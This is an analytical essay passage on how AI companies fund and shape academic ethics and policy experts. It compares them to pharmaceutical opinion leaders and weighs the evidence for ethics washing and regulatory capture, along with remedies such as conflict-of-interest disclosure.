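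Sometimes an academic helps a funder choose which experts to support. Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame writes that Ito described informally advising Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, on which academic AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund. Ito once asked Ochigame whether Schmidt should fund a certain professor. The money was Schmidt's rather than Google's. Ochigame had left the group over Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Ito did not respond to requests for comment.

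### Payments, drafts and careers

In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had helped finance hundreds of papers over the previous decade to defend itself against regulation of its market dominance. The Benton Institute's *Paying Professors* summarises the findings. Stipends ranged from $5,000 to $400,000. Emails from university professors showed that some shared papers with Google before publication and let the company suggest changes. Professors did not always disclose the money.

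Among outside academics, this comes closest to ghost management, but it is still quite different because the professors had written the papers themselves. Most of the papers were about competition rather than AI.

In a blog post that year, *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google said that it requires grantees to disclose its funding and that it pays for individual pieces of research, "not to shape academics' subsequent scholarship". It pointed to three grantees who had argued against it on competition, privacy and equal treatment of internet traffic.

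It is harder to show that companies build careers. Floridi served on Google's short-lived AI ethics board while also advising British and European public bodies, but like Sismondo's Dr Kessel, he might well have become eminent without company support. Ochigame finds it strange that Ito, who had no formal training in AI ethics, came to be seen as an expert on it. Money did help Ito's rise, since he helped direct a $27 million fund for AI ethics at MIT and Harvard, but most of it came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, rather than from companies.

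### Borrowed credibility and ethics washing

Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 to study good practice in AI. Its members included the Media Lab and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to help write a statement on a California bill that would replace cash bail with a system that relied more on algorithms to assess defendants' risk.

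Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether because of their own research. They objected that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. One colleague wrote that the membership of MIT, the ACLU and other non-profits "practically ends up serving a legitimating function". They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. He privately complained to a hedge fund manager that it was watering down the lab's objections, but the lab stayed.

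The final statement added that many experts think courts should never detain anyone based on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a meek concession and says it was easy to make because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold risk-scoring tools. That also means they had little financial stake in the outcome.

The account of this dispute is fairly solid because Ochigame quotes the emails. The article's larger claim, that "ethical AI" was a lobbying strategy to avoid legal restrictions, rests more on interpretation. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who co-chaired the Partnership, did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. Access Now, a human rights organisation, was also disappointed with the Partnership and left in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

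Critics call this "ethics washing". Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, define it as using a research collaboration to divert negative attention from a problem with the sponsor. The researcher lends credibility but can't change what the sponsor does. Herzog and colleagues distinguish this from steering a field, in which researchers adopt the sponsor's questions in place of their own. Researchers may not be able to tell that they are part of ethics washing. For example, a company might endow a professorship because it expects a scandal, and applicants would not know.

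Publicly funded projects can also engage in ethics washing. In a comment under the article, the philosopher Paula Boddington recalls joining an EU-funded genomics project as its ethicist almost twenty years ago. She had basically nothing to do and spent three years inventing tasks. The post existed to improve the project's chances of getting its grant.

### Ethicists on the payroll

The strongest evidence of a company controlling content comes from inside Google. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reported that Google had introduced a review requesting that researchers consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying sensitive topics, such as facial analysis or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

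A senior Google manager told researchers working on a paper about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though not to hide from the real challenges. In the draft, the researchers had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and discriminatory results, but in the published version they wrote that the systems can promote accurate information and fairness. The published version also left out any credit to Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine, so readers would have had no way to know that Google had shaped it.

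Another of the three papers showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its co-author Nicholas Carlini wrote in an email to hundreds of colleagues that the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete references to Google technology. According to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, the company denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected legal terms the authors had used inaccurately. Its executives promised to reform the review.

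Google lost both leaders of its AI ethics team. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who oversaw the research division, said her paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Fortune (2021) reported that Margaret Mitchell, who had warned publicly of "censorship", announced two months after Gebru left that Google had fired her.

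A similar dispute arose at New America, a think tank that had received millions of dollars from Google and Schmidt. In 2017 it parted ways with Barry Lynn, who led its programme on monopolies, after his views reportedly displeased its donors. New America denied that this was the reason (Hackett, 2017, *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*).

The drug industry has been more open than the AI industry about how it deals with critics. *Possession* quotes a firm that advises companies to engage as many experts as possible, "even if those activities are to neutralize a non-advocate".

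Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) reported in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that AI companies have since hired more philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Adam Bales at Google DeepMind, among others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "hundreds of moral philosophers" contributed to ChatGPT's rules, according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*. The article also reports that critics accuse the industry of ethics washing.

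By Herzog and colleagues' definition, the charge depends partly on whether the philosophers can change what their employers do, which outsiders can rarely tell. In an interview excerpted in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane says that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it". But he says the question is no longer merely academic, and cites Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal shows that the company accepted an ethical limit at some disadvantage to itself, but not that its philosophers were the cause.

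### Controlling the data

A company can also shape findings without paying the researchers or editing their papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies do this by controlling data, study design and the choice of collaborators. Most of their examples come from social media.

Meta's project with academics on the 2020 US election shows how this can work. Both academic leads had existing ties to Meta. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. Meta also had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of such content on the platform while the researchers were measuring. The researchers did not disclose these measures when they published.

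Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object that Meta's studies used looser statistical tests for benefits than for harms. In the election project, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time, well under the usual 5% limit. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers called the result not significant. Such corrections are good practice, which weakens this example. The objection is more persuasive about the studies of benefits, one of which accepted results with p-values of up to 0.1.

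In a more recent project, Meta is sharing data about teenagers with four outside labs through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The labs aren't allowed to ask for the specific content the teenagers saw, so they can't look for a harm that Meta has already found. Meta's internal research found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% of what other teenagers saw.

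Drug companies have a similar advantage when they choose the comparison drug or the dose in a trial. AI companies could have it too, because although anyone can test a public chatbot, only its developer has all the records of how people use it. The social media examples show that the risk is real, but not that AI labs have exploited this advantage.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Physician KOLs have no known counterpart among AI experts. There is no evidence that companies write slides that academics may not change, or that staff check whether a lecture influenced its audience. The closest thing is a campaign aimed at influencers, whose appeal is their audience rather than their expertise. Marketing agencies have offered them deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to promote the messages of a group called Build American AI, according to a *WIRED* report excerpted by the Tech Oversight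 Project (2026), which campaigns against Big Tech.

The lack of tracking may be due more to the difficulty of measuring an expert's influence than to restraint by technology companies. A drug company can count prescriptions a month after a dinner talk, but a proposed law can take years to fail and can fail for many reasons. Technology companies' internal files have also been exposed less in court than drug companies' files, so missing evidence of tracking is a weaker sign that it doesn't happen than it would be in medicine.

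A more serious objection is that some funded experts criticise their funders. A drug company would soon stop inviting a speaker who attacked its product, yet the Oxford researchers called for stricter regulation while taking DeepMind's money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also reject "an absolute firewall" between companies and universities, partly because collaboration can give researchers data they could not get otherwise.

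The usual reply is that a company can fund experts who already agree with it, without interfering in their work. Rules about independence do little to prevent this. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI refuses donations that might compromise its independence or restrain its researchers' views, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Such a policy can stop a donor from attaching conditions to a gift, but the donor can still choose researchers whose views it likes.

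Critics can also be useful to a company. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a book by the journalist Rana Foroohar that describes how Google planned and sponsored a conference on competition policy and invited a "token Google critic" to provide some balance.

These replies are reasonable, but together they risk making the theory impossible to test. If agreement shows that a company chose well and criticism shows that it wanted a token critic, nothing an expert writes could count against the theory. A fair test would compare what funded experts and similar unfunded ones wrote before and after the funding began. It would also need to track whose work became more prominent.

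### Money from rivals and foundations

Google used much the same reasoning when it dismissed the Campaign for Accountability's list of Google-funded papers because Oracle had funded the group. Google added that Oracle had also funded hundreds of articles, papers and events.

Oracle's funding does not settle whether the list was accurate. Google's better argument was that the list included work by anyone supported by an organisation Google had ever donated to. Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* acknowledges that some of the academics also objected to being included. Readers can check complaints like these whoever pays for the research, but it is much harder for them to notice the studies that no funder wanted.

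The argument about selection therefore also applies to foundations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement, has given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at American think tanks who study AI and biological risks. It can favour people who share its worries about AI, just as a company can favour people who don't. Critics of industry also depend on such money. Omidyar, one of the investors behind the MIT and Harvard fund that Ochigame criticises, also funds The Intercept, which published the criticism.

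A foundation with no product to sell lacks the simplest commercial motive, so its money is less worrying in that respect. But foundation money is not always clearly separate from commercial interests. Winters (2022) points out in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt has a philanthropic initiative and is also heavily invested in AI companies. An ethicist with a grant from Schmidt would have no company money to declare, even though the donor has a financial stake in the subject.

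## How could funded experts contribute to regulatory capture, and would disclosure prevent it?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it does not harm the public interest.

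Regulators usually know less about a product than the company that makes it, so they ask outside experts for help and prefer those who seem independent. If companies have helped choose or promote those experts, regulators may adopt the industry's view of what the problem is, even if every expert is sincere.

The best example comes from medicine, where researchers held a conference in 2001 called "Androgen Deficiency in Women" to agree on how to define and diagnose the condition. Several companies developing testosterone products for women supported the conference with grants. The outcome mattered to them because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs only for established medical disorders. The organisers also ran a course to teach doctors about the condition. Sismondo writes in *Possession* that the FDA turns to researchers like those at the conference when it has to judge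 the documents on such a disorder. So the same small group of researcher KOLs could define the disorder, teach doctors about it and then advise the regulator on it.

Sismondo does not say that the FDA later approved any of these products, and a condition can be real even if companies paid for the meeting that defined it. The conference shows how experts can make it easier for a company to get approval, but it is not a proven case of capture.

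### Ro Khanna's roundtable

In February 2024 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, invited 22 academics to a closed meeting on AI. He said he wanted them to "bring some objectivity" to a debate in which technology executives were telling Congress how to regulate technology. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars*, 15 of the 22 had ties to Big Tech that Khanna did not disclose.

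Some of these ties were substantial. Fei-Fei Li had been chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, consulted for Meta. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University had received $690,000 from Microsoft for research on automated decisions. She described the money as an unrestricted gift with no obligations. Kristian Lum announced a job at Google DeepMind days after the meeting.

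Other industry ties that the project counted were remote. It included Lawrence Lessig partly because he had founded Creative Commons, a copyright licensing organisation that takes money from Google and Microsoft. Lessig replied that he had stopped chairing its board in 2007 and had raised no money for it since. Markus Anderljung's research centre takes no money from for-profit companies, but he had an unpaid post at a think tank that does. Sarah Myers West was included because Microsoft and Google had helped to launch her institute, AI Now, which later stopped taking money from Big Tech companies and became one of their critics.

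A count that treats Myers West and a Meta consultant alike is a poor measure of how much influence companies had in the room. The article also doesn't mention who funds the Tech Transparency Project, which belongs to the Campaign for Accountability. Google had complained that the Campaign for Accountability received money from Oracle.

Still, Khanna had presented these academics as an alternative to industry, and the public could not tell which of them had worked for industry. That is a reasonable complaint even if all 22 gave excellent advice. Nobody outside the meeting knows what they advised, and Khanna had already introduced a bill to help federal agencies use AI, so his later positions would be hard to blame on the experts.

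### Is there evidence of capture through experts?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named academic capture as an important channel of industry influence in 10 interviews, compared with 15 for agenda-setting and 13 for ordinary advocacy. The interviewer had first shown them a table of possible channels, so they were partly choosing from a list.

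A former congressional staffer said that companies don't have to pay anyone to change their mind, because they can back people whose sincere beliefs already suit them. Sismondo describes drug companies selecting experts in the same way. An AI ethics researcher recalled talking with a group at the FAccT conference who were very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, a large share said they had.

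Companies also help pay for technical experts inside government. The former staffer thought more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be capture, or it could mean that people who understand the technology can see when a strict rule won't work. Most interviewees did not believe industry had captured US AI policy at the time.

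Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they list 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, funding research and hyping technology, and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. But 25 of these articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled specifically on capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation, and 11 of those contained no mechanism. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on which articles are included.

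The coding was also difficult. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, as is normal, but with so little initial agreement, another team could easily have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their data can't support that conclusion, because many of the mechanisms are only attempts at influence. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, for example, a company's hype about its product counts as capture only if a harmful policy follows.

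Public comments show more directly what reaches regulators. When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment, and the agency has to consider the comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture. The study used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information.

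In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and more than three times as many legal ones, so some of the industry's evidence may arrive through them. These counts exclude reports that commenters attached to their submissions.

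Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their study is good evidence against that idea, but it barely tests whether funded experts contribute to capture, because it recorded where cited researchers worked, not who had funded them. If a charity cited a university paper that Google had paid for, the paper would count as university research. An earlier study of comments on tobacco rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, did look for conflicts of interest, and found that opponents of the rules relied more on conflicted sources than supporters did. Checking the sources cited in AI comments for the same conflicts would be a much better test.

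### Who gets accused of capture?

Capture can produce rules that are too weak or too strict. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies want demanding rules, such as licences, to keep new competitors out. Later researchers widened the idea to include companies that want weak rules or none. A funded expert could encourage weak rules by telling regulators that a danger is speculative, or strict ones by telling them that only the largest companies can handle it safely.

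Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another said AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to care, but that argument is weaker now than it was in early 2024.

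In public debate, companies that call for stricter rules are often the ones accused of regulatory capture. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require leading AI developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

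Sacks is partly right, since Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than a start-up could. But a proposal that isn't law can't yet have caused regulatory capture, and a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad for the public. The accusation would need evidence that the testing protects Anthropic's position more than it protects other people. It is also convenient for companies that want no rules. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that make it, and cite research on how talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

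### What has disclosure done in medicine?

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010. It requires makers of drugs and medical devices to record their payments to doctors, starting in August 2013, and report them to the government each year for publication.

The threat of publicity may have had some effect even before the reporting began. Moynihan (2012), in *Kissing goodbye to key opinion leaders*, wrote that public scrutiny was causing many American doctors to avoid company invitations to speak or advise. He was discussing a business intelligence firm's report, so this is the industry's impression rather than a measured decline.

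*Act II of the Sunshine Act* (2014), an essay in a medical journal, argues that publishing payments will reduce companies' influence only if somebody penalises the doctors who accept them, and that patients are badly placed to do so. It also predicts that firms will underreport payments and turn to non-physician prescribers, whom the law did not cover.

Colleagues may not penalize experts for industry ties either. A medical researcher told Sismondo that outsiders look askance at a speaker with a long list of company ties, while a common reaction inside medicine is "I wish I were like him." In that setting, disclosing ties can raise a speaker's standing. *Dangers of disclosure*, by Ruth Williams, reported that the editors of *PLoS Medicine* feared disclosure could make bias worse.

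Sismondo (2013), in *Key opinion leaders and the corruption of medical knowledge*, has a more basic objection. He thinks the main problem is that a few companies with narrow interests have too much power over how medical knowledge is produced, circulated and used. Disclosure lets patients see which doctors took money, but it doesn't reduce that power. A company could report every fee accurately and still decide which trials to run and which experts to promote.

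### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers have recently begun to argue about disclosure in their own field. By 6 July 2026, about 170 people had signed an open letter by the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender asking philosophy journals to require conflict of interest disclosures. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor, one of the researchers behind the work on "industrial selection", as saying there has been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the last five years.

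Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) excerpts a letter asking all philosophy journals to make authors declare ties that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. These ties include grants, jobs, investments, unpaid consulting, free access to a company's data or models, and close personal relationships with its employees. Some journals already have such rules. For example, Philosophy of Science's *Publishing ethics* requires a declaration of competing interests from every author.

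O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, call disclosure "one easy first step" and say it probably won't be the last. An editor of *The Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal would consider the proposal before reopening for submissions. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether later steps would include refusing to review industry-funded papers. Callender answered that they were advocating "transparency, not disassociation", though he personally thinks disassociation is right in special cases such as tobacco. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the paperwork, since he could not possibly work out who had sponsored all his conference trips in the last twenty years.

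In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar (2026) accepts that authors with industry money should disclose it, but objects that the letter focuses on the wrong bias. He says that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, partly because critical papers are easier to publish and partly because AI threatens academics' status. If so, a few industry-funded enthusiasts would make the field slightly more balanced. He also fears that people who compare AI companies to tobacco companies will demand more than disclosure, because nobody thinks disclosure is enough for tobacco lobbyists.

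Callender replied that a small minority can do a lot of damage. Most research linking tobacco to lung cancer had public or non-profit funding, and only a handful of scientists led climate change denial, but legislators and the media gave them outsized attention. Kumar responded that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than companies do.

Kumar may be right about philosophy journals, although he gives no count of the papers. Callender has the better argument about regulation, because legislators hear from a limited number of experts rather than weighing the whole literature. Khanna heard from 22 people, and a company that wants a friendly expert at a hearing has to find only one.

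The letter's effect would also be limited because a rule for journals does not apply to a private meeting in Congress. Birhane and colleagues ask for conflict-of-interest declarations in regulatory processes as well as in publications, which would have covered Khanna's roundtable if the rule extended to informal meetings. In the comments under O'Connor and Callender's post, J.P. Loo suggested a public register of each academic's interests, so that people would not have to update old papers and a congressional office could check the register before sending out invitations.

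A disclosure can also be accurate but too vague to be useful. Wei and colleagues did their study of capture at RAND, a research organisation, and credit "gifts from RAND supporters" for funding it. Readers can't tell from this whether any of those supporters has a stake in AI.

The best argument for compulsory disclosure may be that it would help researchers find out whether funding influences experts. Callender himself calls the Grey Hoodie study dated and its dataset "super small", and the study had to leave many professors unclassified because public records were lacking. If the dates, amounts and purposes of grants were on record, researchers could check whether experts' advice to regulators changed after they received the money.

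### Separating experts from company money

The alternative to disclosure is sequestration, which Sismondo uses to mean separating drug companies' research from their marketing. He admits this would be difficult. At an AI company, it might mean keeping lawyers and public relations staff away from research papers, the opposite of what Google did with its review of sensitive topics. Under sequestration, outside experts who study or advise on AI policy would take no industry money.

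Excluding experts with industry ties would deal with the payments more thoroughly than disclosure does, but a lot depends on what counts as a tie. If Khanna had excluded everyone on the Tech Transparency Project's list, he would have had seven academics left and lost Myers West, who could have told him a good deal about Big Tech's influence. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that few credible leaders on AI policy were both unaffiliated with industry and uninterested in working for it later.

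A strict ban on industry ties could also make it harder to study large models, because university researchers often depend on companies for the computing power. In the philosophers' letter, free access to a model counts as a tie to be declared. A strict ban would make researchers give up that access, even if they were using it to look for dangers. Ajunwa argues that academics should use industry resources for research that benefits the public, and that if they avoided all contact with companies, they couldn't show them the ethical and legal problems with their products.

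There are milder options. The University of California still accepts tobacco money, but Callender says each offer triggers a special review. In a discussion published by the economics site ProMarket, an editor describes a proposal to give heavily conflicted research less weight in promotion decisions. That would at least penalize scholars for industry ties, which *Act II of the Sunshine Act* considers essential. But it would punish good research along with bad, and young academics without other funding would probably suffer most.

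Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for researchers, public computing resources and more technical staff in government. These measures are expensive, but they would let more academics turn companies down and make regulators less dependent on whichever experts are available. They would not give regulators access to companies' internal records, so Wei and colleagues also suggest reporting and monitoring requirements that would let regulators check what companies tell them.
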